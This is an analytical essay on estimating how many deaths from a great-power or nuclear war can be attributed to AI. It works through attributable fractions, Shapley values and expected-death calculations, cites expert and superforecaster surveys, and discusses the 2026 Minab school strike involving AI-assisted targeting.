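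As a check, Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's forecast. The third of experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who guessed best. This suggests that some of the highest forecasts came from people who misjudged their colleagues' opinions, though not necessarily the risk. But on the questions about events before 2030, experts who guessed better tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

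The sample also has gaps. The survey was only in English, few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, and most worked at universities or think tanks. Chinese and Russian officers might see very different dangers.

Forecasts are more useful for finding out why people disagree. Peter Scoblic, who studies prediction and nuclear weapons at the think tank New America, reluctantly gave odds of nuclear war so that he and a forecasting researcher could see where they differed. Kwong and colleagues used their workshops in the same way and concluded that governments pay too little attention to preventing nuclear alerts and to stopping a war after the first explosion. Forecasters can also work on questions that are settled sooner. During the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran crises, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting estimated the chances of particular next steps within 12 hours, according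 to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*. Enough of these forecasts could eventually form a track record, though only for the early stages of a crisis.

A reasonable range for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is 1% to 5%. This range is not a margin of error, since half of the experts gave answers above 5% and many superforecasters answered below 1%.

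## How much of the death toll should be attributed to AI

A war between the United States and China would have several causes, which might include competition over AI, the dispute over Taiwan and the mistakes of particular leaders. Attributing every death to AI would therefore exaggerate its role, but some deaths might still be attributable to it even though people gave the orders, because the race may have influenced their decisions.

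The usual solution is to compare two worlds. AI's share of the toll is the expected deaths with AI minus the expected deaths without it. Let p be the probability of an outcome, such as a conventional war, with AI, and q its probability without AI. Let D be the number of people that outcome kills with AI, and E the number it kills without AI. Summing over all the outcomes gives

AI's share = sum of pD − sum of qE.

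Subtracting pE from each outcome and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the share into two parts:

AI's share = sum of (p − q)E + sum of p(D − E).

The first part is the change in each outcome's probability, multiplied by the deaths it would cause without AI. The second part is the change in each outcome's death toll, multiplied by its probability with AI. The table uses invented numbers.

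| Outcome | Probability without AI | Probability with AI | Deaths without AI | Deaths with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war | 4% | 5% | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0.4% | 0.5% | 50 million | 50 million |

Expected deaths are 204,000 without AI and 256,000 with it, so AI's share is 52,000. The change in probabilities accounts for 51,000 of these, including 50,000 from a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war. The other 1,000 come from deadlier conventional fighting.

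The split is slightly arbitrary because some of the extra conventional deaths happen because the war is both more likely and deadlier. The formula counts these deaths in the second part. Counting them in the first would change the parts to 51,200 and 800, but the total would still be 52,000.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists often express a share of this kind as a fraction of the total risk. If AI changes only the probability of a war, the attributable fraction is (p − q)/p. The relative risk, RR, is p/q, so the fraction can also be written as

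(RR − 1)/RR.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. If AI raises the probability of a war from 4% to 5%, the extra percentage point makes the war 25% more likely than it was before, but AI accounts for only 20% of the new risk, since that point is one of five.

AI may raise some risks more than others. Suppose that in the earlier example it made a conventional war 1.5 times as likely and a nuclear war only 1.1 times as likely, without changing either death toll. AI would then account for about 32% of the wars but only 10% of the expected deaths, because nearly all of those deaths come from the nuclear war. Someone who correctly believes that AI is a major cause of war could therefore still greatly overestimate how many deaths to attribute to it.

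No published study appears to estimate the relative risk of a great-power war with and without AI. The nearest figure is the median expert's estimate that restricting AI in nuclear command would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, which implies a relative risk of 1.25 without the restriction. This figure covers only the risk that one policy would remove.

### Which world to compare with

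"Without AI" can mean several things. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe on the world's current course is 2.5%.

| Comparison | Chance of a nuclear catastrophe | Relative risk | AI's share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without advanced AI | 2.0% | 1.25 | 20% |
| A world with slower AI | 2.2% | 1.14 | 12% |
| The same AI, but no race | 1.5% | 1.67 | 40% |

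The last row has the lowest risk because I assumed nothing about technology except that governments keep its benefits.

The great powers could still use AI to expose false alarms or check that a rival was keeping an agreement, but they would no longer fear being left behind. Someone who worries more about AI finding submarines than about the AI race would expect a higher risk in that world.

The world without advanced AI is the hardest to imagine. The United States and China would still have had the Taiwan dispute and would probably have competed over some other technology. An estimate that assumes all the hostility now connected with AI would disappear therefore attributes too many deaths to AI.

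If the United States and China both slowed AI development, they would have more time to arrange inspections. If only the United States slowed down, China would have less reason to attack out of fear of falling behind, but the United States might have more.

The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A government considering a treaty to end the race needs the last row of the table, while one considering a joint slowdown needs the middle row. The last row is the closest estimate of deaths caused by competition over AI, but it leaves out some wars that AI could cause without a race, such as one started by a false alarm from faulty warning software.

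### Causes that work together

Suppose a war that killed a million people required both an AI race and a dispute over Taiwan. Without the race there would have been no war, so AI's share is a million deaths. The same reasoning gives the Taiwan dispute a million deaths, so the two shares add up to 200% of the toll.

The Shapley value avoids this. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Whichever of the AI race and the Taiwan dispute is added first contributes no deaths, and the second contributes a million. Each cause therefore averages 500,000 deaths, or half the toll.

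The method also works with probabilities. These are invented chances of a war:

| | No AI race | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| No Taiwan dispute | 1% | 2% |
| Taiwan dispute | 3% | 10% |

Removing the race would lower the risk from 10% to 3%, so its attributable fraction is 70%. Removing the dispute instead would lower the risk to 2%, so its attributable fraction is 80%. The Shapley value of the race is 4 points, the average of the 1 point it adds without the dispute (from 1% to 2%) and the 7 points it adds with the dispute (from 3% to 10%). The Shapley value of the dispute is 5 points, and the remaining point is the risk with neither.

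Shapley values are useful for dividing blame, but they can mislead someone deciding what to do. In this example, ending the AI race would cut the risk by 7 points, not the 4 that Shapley values assign to it. The values also depend on how the analyst divides up the causes. In the million-death example, an analyst could split the Taiwan dispute into China's claim to the island and America's commitment to it, both necessary for the war. AI's share would then fall from a half to a third, even though the war would be the same.

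Comparing the death toll with and without each cause undercounts when either cause would have been enough to start the war. If the Taiwan dispute would have led to the same war without the AI race, and the race would have led to it without the dispute, removing either one would prevent no deaths. The comparison therefore attributes no deaths to either cause, even if the war kills a million people. The Shapley value still attributes half the deaths to each.

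### Wars that AI moves or prevents

AI could also bring forward a war that would have happened later anyway. Suppose the annual chance of war without AI is 0.2% for 20 years. With AI, it is 0.3% for the first ten years and 0.1% for the next ten, perhaps because the two countries eventually learn to manage the technology. Over the first decade, AI's share of the risk is about 33%. Over the full 20 years it is about zero, since the chance of war is about 3.9% either way.

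Any estimate needs a fixed period, because AI might bring a war forward rather than create it. The 2024 expert survey covered the years to 2045, so a war that AI moved from 2050 to 2040 would look like one that AI had created. Bringing a war forward also does harm that a count of deaths misses. A million people who die in 2030 instead of 2040 could lose ten million years of life in total. Governments might also have used the extra years to avoid the war.

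If the AI race caused the loss of power that a preventive attacker feared, then it caused the war and did not just change its date. The race can seem to have affected only the timing, because the attacker chooses when to fight.

AI could prevent some wars as well. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next 20 years:

| What AI changes | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| War happens with or without AI | 12 |
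| AI prevents a war | 8 |
| AI causes a war | 13 |
| No war with or without AI | 967 |

There are 20 wars without AI and 25 with it, so the relative risk is 1.25 and the attributable fraction is 20%. But 13 of the 25 wars with AI, or 52%, would not have happened without it. The 20% figure is right for AI's overall effect on risk. If one of the 25 wars had broken out, the probability that AI had caused it would be 52%.

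The difference matters for policy because banning AI would avoid 13 wars but allow eight that AI would have prevented, while a measure that removed only the dangerous uses could in principle avoid all 13 without allowing the other eight. If AI instead prevented 15 wars and caused ten, there would be only 15 wars with it, and the attributable fraction would be −33%. In that case it is clearer to say how many deaths AI prevents on balance.

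### The same deaths under two headings

Estimates of nuclear risk and AI risk could both include a nuclear war over AI. Suppose researchers expect 100,000 deaths from nuclear war and 60,000 from AI, and both figures include the same 20,000 deaths from nuclear wars that AI would cause. Adding the figures counts those 20,000 deaths twice, giving 160,000 expected deaths instead of 140,000.

The overlap also means that the benefits of preventing these wars can be counted twice. A charity that works on nuclear weapons and one that works on AI could each correctly claim that success would save the same 20,000 people, but if one succeeds, the other can no longer save them. A donor who added the two claims together would wrongly expect to save 40,000.

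An analyst can avoid double counting by subtracting the overlap or by putting each death under only one heading. Both methods give a correct total, but the second can make one of the risks look smaller than it is. If every nuclear death goes under nuclear risk, for example, the estimate for AI risk leaves out deaths from nuclear wars that AI competition brought on.

### Where researchers have drawn the line

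Many researchers divide AI risks into misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and accidents, in which AI behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division puts too much attention on the last step before the harm. It adds *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes circumstances in ways that push even careful, well-meaning people towards dangerous decisions.

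One historical example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize, and to mobilize completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. AI that made second-strike forces easier to find could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Comparing worlds with and without AI accounts for this kind of effect, whereas a list of AI misuses and malfunctions would leave it out.

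Structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse, so its deaths can't simply be added to theirs. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Early commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop and that engineers had turned off its emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that sensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors. That makes the crash both an accident and a result of competition. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also notes that the category would have vague boundaries if it were defined as risks with especially important structural causes.

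In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something a *risk factor* if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He measures a factor's effect by how much the total risk would fall without it. One of his main examples is great-power war, which he guesses accounts for about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so war's share is more than a percentage point.

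In Ord's example, the threat of war is a risk factor that makes other disasters more likely, including disasters from AI. In a war over AI, AI is the risk factor and war is the disaster. Both can be true, and adding the two effects together would count some deaths twice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers AI as a risk factor without assuming that it is superintelligent.

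The survey that comes closest to this question is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios. Seventy-five replied. One scenario was a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse, and that would not have been an existential catastrophe without them. In this scenario, people deliberately cause the harm, with nuclear or any other weapons.

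The median probability for each of the five named scenarios, including war, was between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. Respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

These figures estimate how likely a catastrophe caused by AI is to be a war. They don't estimate the share of the risk of war that is due to AI, which is what an attributable fraction measures. The survey also leaves out any war from which humanity eventually recovers, even one that kills five billion people.

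Its test also counts a war in full if there would have been no catastrophe without AI, and otherwise not at all. In the example with 1,000 versions of the future, 13 of the 25 wars would pass such a test, which gives 52%, while AI's net effect is 20%.

The survey's overall definition of an AI catastrophe was broader still, covering any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that happened because nobody had built a well-designed AGI that would have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. One respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them.

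Researchers also disagree about which category of AI risk a war belongs in. Clarke and colleagues excluded from their misuse scenario any war that would not have happened without AI, to avoid counting it twice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives an unusually destructive war fought with AI as an example of misuse. Misuse would therefore look more dangerous in the second paper partly because the category covers more.

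Forecasting tournaments also need a rule on causes, because someone has to decide whether an event counts. The 2024 nuclear survey classified events by the weapon used, whatever started the war. That rule is easy to apply but gives no information about AI's part in the war. Judges could instead consider whether the war would have happened without AI, but they could argue about the answer for years.

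The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate questions on nuclear weapons and AI, so adding the answers could count a nuclear war over AI twice. The tournament also asked about catastrophes from all causes together, which avoids the double counting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster 9%.

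Participants who gave higher forecasts for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons. Some of them may have had the same wars in mind for both questions. But their forecasts for biological risks were higher too, so general pessimism probably explains the pattern better.

Newer work has focused more on how AI could lead to disaster than on how much of the harm to attribute to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) aims to map scenarios as detailed chains of causes, so that people can look for safeguards at each stage. No survey since 2020 appears to have asked how much of the risk of a great-power war is due to AI.

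### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, to help hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

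The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so the public account depends on officials who spoke to reporters. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what they told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances and a dividing wall for years. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

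The officials blamed outdated intelligence, the site's misclassification, the short time for choosing targets and heavy reliance on AI. O'Connor also blames ignored warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found officers had missed an analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information with each other.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed, and that their users may have been unable to keep up. AI could still have contributed to the deaths, because software that works as intended can let officers approve targets faster than they can check them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call that a structural risk. The technology historian Kevin Baker, whom techyes quotes, similarly argued in *The Guardian* that "a chatbot did not kill those children." He blamed the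 people who had failed to update a database and those who had built a system fast enough to make that mistake deadly.

There is also a good case that the strike could have happened without AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades, and that people would have reviewed it in the day or two before the attack. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Former officers said the military would have removed the site if anyone had identified it as a school.

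American forces have made similar mistakes before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI involved, killing 290 people.

These accounts leave the old database record as a necessary cause, but the role of AI is much less certain. Suppose there was a 60% chance that a slower campaign without AI would have hit the school anyway, and no chance of a strike if the record had been correct. The 156 deaths could then be divided in two ways:

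| Cause | Deaths expected to be avoided by removing it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | 156 | 125 |
| AI-assisted targeting | 62 | 31 |
| Total | 218 | 156 |

The 60% is invented, and an actual estimate could be much higher or lower. But the example shows why "AI killed 156 people" and "AI had nothing to do with it" are both poor summaries. The OECD's public database of AI incidents comes close to the first. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), one of its entries, describes more than 175 civilian deaths as the result of an attack to which AI contributed. The entry is AI-generated and is not an official OECD view. Adding up the tolls in such entries would attribute every death to AI, however small its role.

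The best evidence would come from comparing similar strikes with and without AI. The war with Iran offers little to compare because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the earlier introduction of military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This casts doubt on claims that AI makes strikes safer, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the targets or the rules for attacking them could have changed at the same time.

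Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without those checks, a military cannot know whether its AI is making things better or worse.

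## From probabilities and death tolls to expected deaths

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of expected deaths from a great-power war over AI, but the existing forecasts and death tolls are enough for rough calculations. These multiply the deaths in each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The combined calculations below are illustrations, and several of their inputs are invented.

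### A limit on AI in nuclear command as a stand-in

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert expected a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command to cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and the median superforecaster expected a cut of 0.04 points. If those reductions roughly equal the risk that AI adds, multiplying each by a death toll gives the expected deaths that AI adds by 2045.

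| Deaths in each catastrophe | Expected deaths (experts) | Expected deaths (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million, the survey's threshold | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| 360 million, direct deaths in the largest war in the famine study | 1.8 million | 144,000 |
| 5.34 billion, famine deaths in the same war | 27 million | 2.1 million |

The first row is a minimum. The last is close to a maximum because it assumes that every catastrophe is a general nuclear war, that 150 Tg of soot reaches the stratosphere, and that food trade stops.

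Using median answers makes the totals too low. A quarter of the experts expected a cut of at least 3 points, and none of the counted answers was an increase. The average cut must therefore be at least 0.875 points, the average of the lowest possible answers in each quarter of the group (0, 0, 0.5 and 3). At 360 million deaths per war, that is about 3.2 million expected deaths instead of 1.8 million. The same method raises the superforecasters' total from 144,000 to about 220,000.

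The stand-in may also be too low because the moratorium would not affect most of the AI race and because smaller wars do not count.

The estimate could be too high because some of the benefit might have little to do with AI. Five rivals that agreed to assess risks and discuss cyberattacks might trust each other more in any crisis. The moratorium would also still allow any uses of AI that prevent wars, so it could remove more risk than AI adds on balance. Some of the risk it removes would also exist without any competition. The estimate still seems more likely to be too low than too high, because the policy doesn't address the main ways rivalry could lead to war.

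### If AI made US–China fighting more likely

A second calculation starts with the war. Suppose AI raises the chance of fighting between the United States and China before 2030 from 10% to 15%. The increase is invented, but the 10% and the other inputs are the experts' medians.

1. The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is 5%. Fighting multiplies it by 1.8, which gives 9%.
2. For the overall chance to be 5%, the chance without fighting must be (5% − 10% × 9%) ÷ 90%, or 4.56%.
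3. With a 15% chance of fighting, the overall chance becomes 15% × 9% + 85% × 4.56%, or 5.22%.

AI therefore adds about 0.22 percentage points to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. In this example, it accounts for a third of the risk of fighting but about 4% of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, because most of the experts' 5% comes from other rivalries. If AI also raised the superforecasters' 6% chance of fighting by half, to 9%, it would add about 0.03 points to their 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

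The calculation assumes that the fighting would cause the entire gap between 4.56% and 9%. If half of the gap arose because fighting is a sign that the risk was already higher, AI would add only 0.11 percentage points. But the estimate could be too low, because it covers only fighting before 2030, and AI could also help start a war in the 2030s.

The formula agrees fairly well with the experts' separate answers about which rivalry would be to blame. Assuming a 10% chance of fighting, it attributes 0.44 percentage points of their 5% to a US–China war, while those answers imply 0.5 to 0.75 points.

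### Adding conventional war and famine

The next table converts those probabilities into expected deaths under the following assumptions. Conventional fighting kills 200,000 people, roughly the upper estimate for a war of several months over Taiwan. In one war out of ten, a smaller nuclear exchange kills another 2.6 million, the toll in von Hippel and Lisowski's model. A nuclear catastrophe kills 100 million people directly, and one catastrophe in four causes a famine that kills a billion more. The one-in-ten and one-in-four rates are invented.

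| What the extra wars bring | Added probability | Deaths | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fighting | 5 points | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Smaller nuclear exchange | 0.5 points | 2.6 million | 13,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, direct deaths | 0.22 points | 100 million | 222,000 |
| Famine | 0.056 points | 1 billion | 556,000 |
| Total | | | 801,000 |

In this calculation, conventional fighting is more than 20 times as likely as a nuclear catastrophe but contributes only about 1% of the expected deaths. It would have to kill 4.4 million people on average to match the expected direct deaths from nuclear catastrophes, and nearly 16 million to match the expected deaths from direct effects and famine together.

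An average of several million is possible if the most destructive conventional wars are common enough. Using one version of their data, Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average toll of wars above a given size is 1.6 to 7.5 times the recorded average. Multiplying the 200,000 by 7.5 would raise the first row to 75,000, only a third of the direct nuclear deaths. *Can a war cause human extinction*, an analysis of combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, argues that very large wars become rare faster than a power law predicts, which would lower the average.

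Conventional deaths matter much more to someone who thinks a US–China war would almost certainly stay non-nuclear. Without the last three rows, the total is 10,000.

Conventional wars also matter when a policy makes them more likely while reducing the risk of nuclear catastrophe. In *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, James Scouras argues that nuclear weapons may have prevented large conventional wars between the major powers. Suppose a policy weakened deterrence but cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the policy would avoid 100,000 expected deaths. It would lose that benefit if it also made a conventional war with a million deaths 10 percentage points more likely.

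### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges for the multiplier and the chance of a nuclear catastrophe cover the middle half of the experts' answers, and the other ranges are judgements.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the chance of fighting | +5 points | −2 to +10 points | −320,000 to 1.6 million |
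| How much fighting multiplies the nuclear risk | 1.8 | 1 to 5 | 23,000 to 3.9 million |
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 180,000 to 2.9 million |
| Chance that a catastrophe causes famine | 25% | 0% to 100% | 250,000 to 2.5 million |
| Famine deaths | 1 billion | 200 million to 3 billion | 360,000 to 1.9 million |
| Direct deaths in a catastrophe | 100 million | 10 to 200 million | 600,000 to 1.0 million |
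| Deaths in conventional fighting | 200,000 | 14,000 to 5 million | 790,000 to 1.0 million |

The multiplier changes the result most, by a factor of about 170. At the multiplier's lowest value, fighting does not change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, so only the first two kinds of death remain. The chance of a catastrophe has the next largest effect when the inputs are compared by their highest totals.

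These two inputs cannot sensibly both be at the top of their ranges. An expert who started at 18.5% and multiplied by 5 would have to believe that any US–China fighting with 500 deaths had a 92.5% chance of leading to a nuclear catastrophe.

AI's effect on the chance of fighting still deserves the most attention, because it is the only input that could make the total negative and no survey has measured it. Its range in the table could easily be too narrow. In Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025), forecasters gave a 49% chance that US–China fighting would kill at least 100 people before 2050. If AI accounted for a fifth of that chance, it would be adding about 10 percentage points, though over a longer period than the table covers.

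The size of the war seems to matter less here than in the first calculation. There, raising the death toll from 10 million to 5.34 billion multiplied the result by 534, while switching from experts to superforecasters divided it by only 12.5. But each row of the first table uses one death toll for every catastrophe. Death tolls vary between wars, so a better estimate averages over small and large ones, as the second calculation does.

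### Why the average is so far above the median

With the starting values above, AI would cause an extra war in 500 of 10,000 possible futures. About 22 of those wars would lead to a nuclear catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and five or six of those catastrophes would cause a famine. The median extra war would kill 200,000 people, but the average would be 16 million. The famines would cause about 70% of all the deaths. AI would add no war in the other 9,500 futures, so the median number of extra deaths across all 10,000 is zero.

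Published forecasts are skewed in the same way. Vasco Grilo, in *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war*, fitted a curve to Metaculus forecasts of how many nuclear weapons would explode if at least one did in an attack before 2050. The median was 35 explosions, about a tenth of the average of 342.

The expected death toll also depends on how disagreeing estimates are combined. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' estimates of the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them with a geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 10%, while the ordinary average is 17%. Someone who thought each forecaster equally likely to be right would multiply the death toll by 17%.

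Ordinary averages have a weakness too, because one badly chosen extreme can dominate them. Grilo had two very different figures for soot per kiloton, one based on the Los Alamos work and one on Toon's, and took their geometric mean. Fitting a skewed curve to the two figures and using its average would have more than doubled the soot estimate, but a slightly different and equally reasonable-looking curve gave an average 16 times higher than Toon's figure. He therefore kept the geometric mean. This avoids an absurd result but may leave out some of the worst cases, which contribute most to expected deaths.

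### Published totals for nuclear war

Several researchers have estimated expected deaths from nuclear war or published the figures needed to calculate them. None separates out the deaths attributable to AI. The first and third totals below come from multiplying the published figures.

| Source | What it covers | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
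| Tan (2023), in *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* | Direct and famine deaths in an average nuclear war | 0.64% | 3.22 billion | 21 million |
| Grilo | Famine from cooling after a large nuclear war | 0.13% | 392 million | 500,000 |
| Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* | Direct deaths in a US–Russian war | 0.38% | 51 million | 190,000 |
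| *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* | Nuclear winter | — | — | 75,000 |

The highest total is about 275 times the lowest, partly because the totals cover different things. But Tan's total is 40 times Grilo's mainly because Tan gives the war five times the probability and eight times the death toll.

Famine makes up 97% of the deaths in Tan's average war. Tan found no climate estimate for a war between the United States and China, so he scaled the estimate for a US–Russian war by urban population density and the number of warheads. That gave 5.48 billion famine deaths, in addition to 206 million direct deaths. The famine figure looks far too high, because it extends the most severe published famine estimate to a war that would probably burn fewer cities. Tan spent only a week on the report and says he has low confidence in it.

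Grilo starts with a 32% chance of a nuclear attack before 2050 and a 10.3% chance that such an attack would grow to at least 1,070 explosions, which together give a 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war. He expects such a war to put 22 Tg of soot into the stratosphere and the resulting cooling to starve 4.4% of humanity, or 392 million people. Multiplying that toll by the chance of war gives 12.9 million expected deaths before 2050. His famine estimate is much lower than Xia and co-authors' for similar amounts of soot because he assumes that trade continues, households stop wasting food and people eat the grain now fed to animals. He leaves out hunger caused by wrecked ports and roads.

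*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* gets its low total by assuming that people would usually prevent the famine. Most of its expected deaths come from the minority of cases in which they fail. In the model, a breakdown in trade is catastrophic however much the world cools, so the estimate depends heavily on whether governments would keep trading after a nuclear war. No past war provides enough evidence to tell whether they would. One reader replied that the few existing studies of nuclear winter do not justify much confidence in any conclusion.

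Famine could add many more deaths to the Rethink Priorities figures. Rodriguez's *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war* puts the chance that a US–Russian war would produce at least 50 Tg of smoke at 11%. If a famine on that scale killed 2.5 billion people, it would add about a million expected deaths a year to the 190,000 direct ones. Her first version put the chance at just under 1%. She then fixed three typing errors in her formulas and allowed for several warheads on each large city, among other changes.

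### Forecasts that include AI

One Samotsvety forecaster came close to comparing the risk of war with and without advanced AI. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a war that directly kills more than a million people in a year at about 60% with superintelligence and about 25% without it.

Together these give 40% × 60% + 60% × 25%, or 39%. Superintelligence therefore adds 14 points, about 36% of the risk. At the threshold of a million deaths, that is at least 140,000 expected deaths over ten years. The estimate is one person's rough guess. It covers every kind of war, and the comparison world still includes weaker AI. The group as a whole put the chance of such a war at 23% and of a third world war at 12%.

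The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts, collected from a panel between May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 1% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

A tenth of humanity is 830 million people, so these forecasts imply at least 8 million expected deaths by 2050 with slow progress and 42 million with rapid progress. The forecasts cover every kind of AI catastrophe, including AI that escapes human control. In the 2020 survey, AI safety and governance researchers gave each named scenario, including war, an average share of 15% to 18%. If war's share is 15%, it accounts for about 1.2 million expected deaths with slow progress and 6.2 million with rapid progress.

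That range overlaps with the totals from the first two calculations, but the agreement is weak evidence. The 15% comes from a question about existential catastrophes, which are worse than the ones the panel considered. It is also unclear whether the panel's experts would count a nuclear war as AI-related if people started it because they feared losing the AI race.
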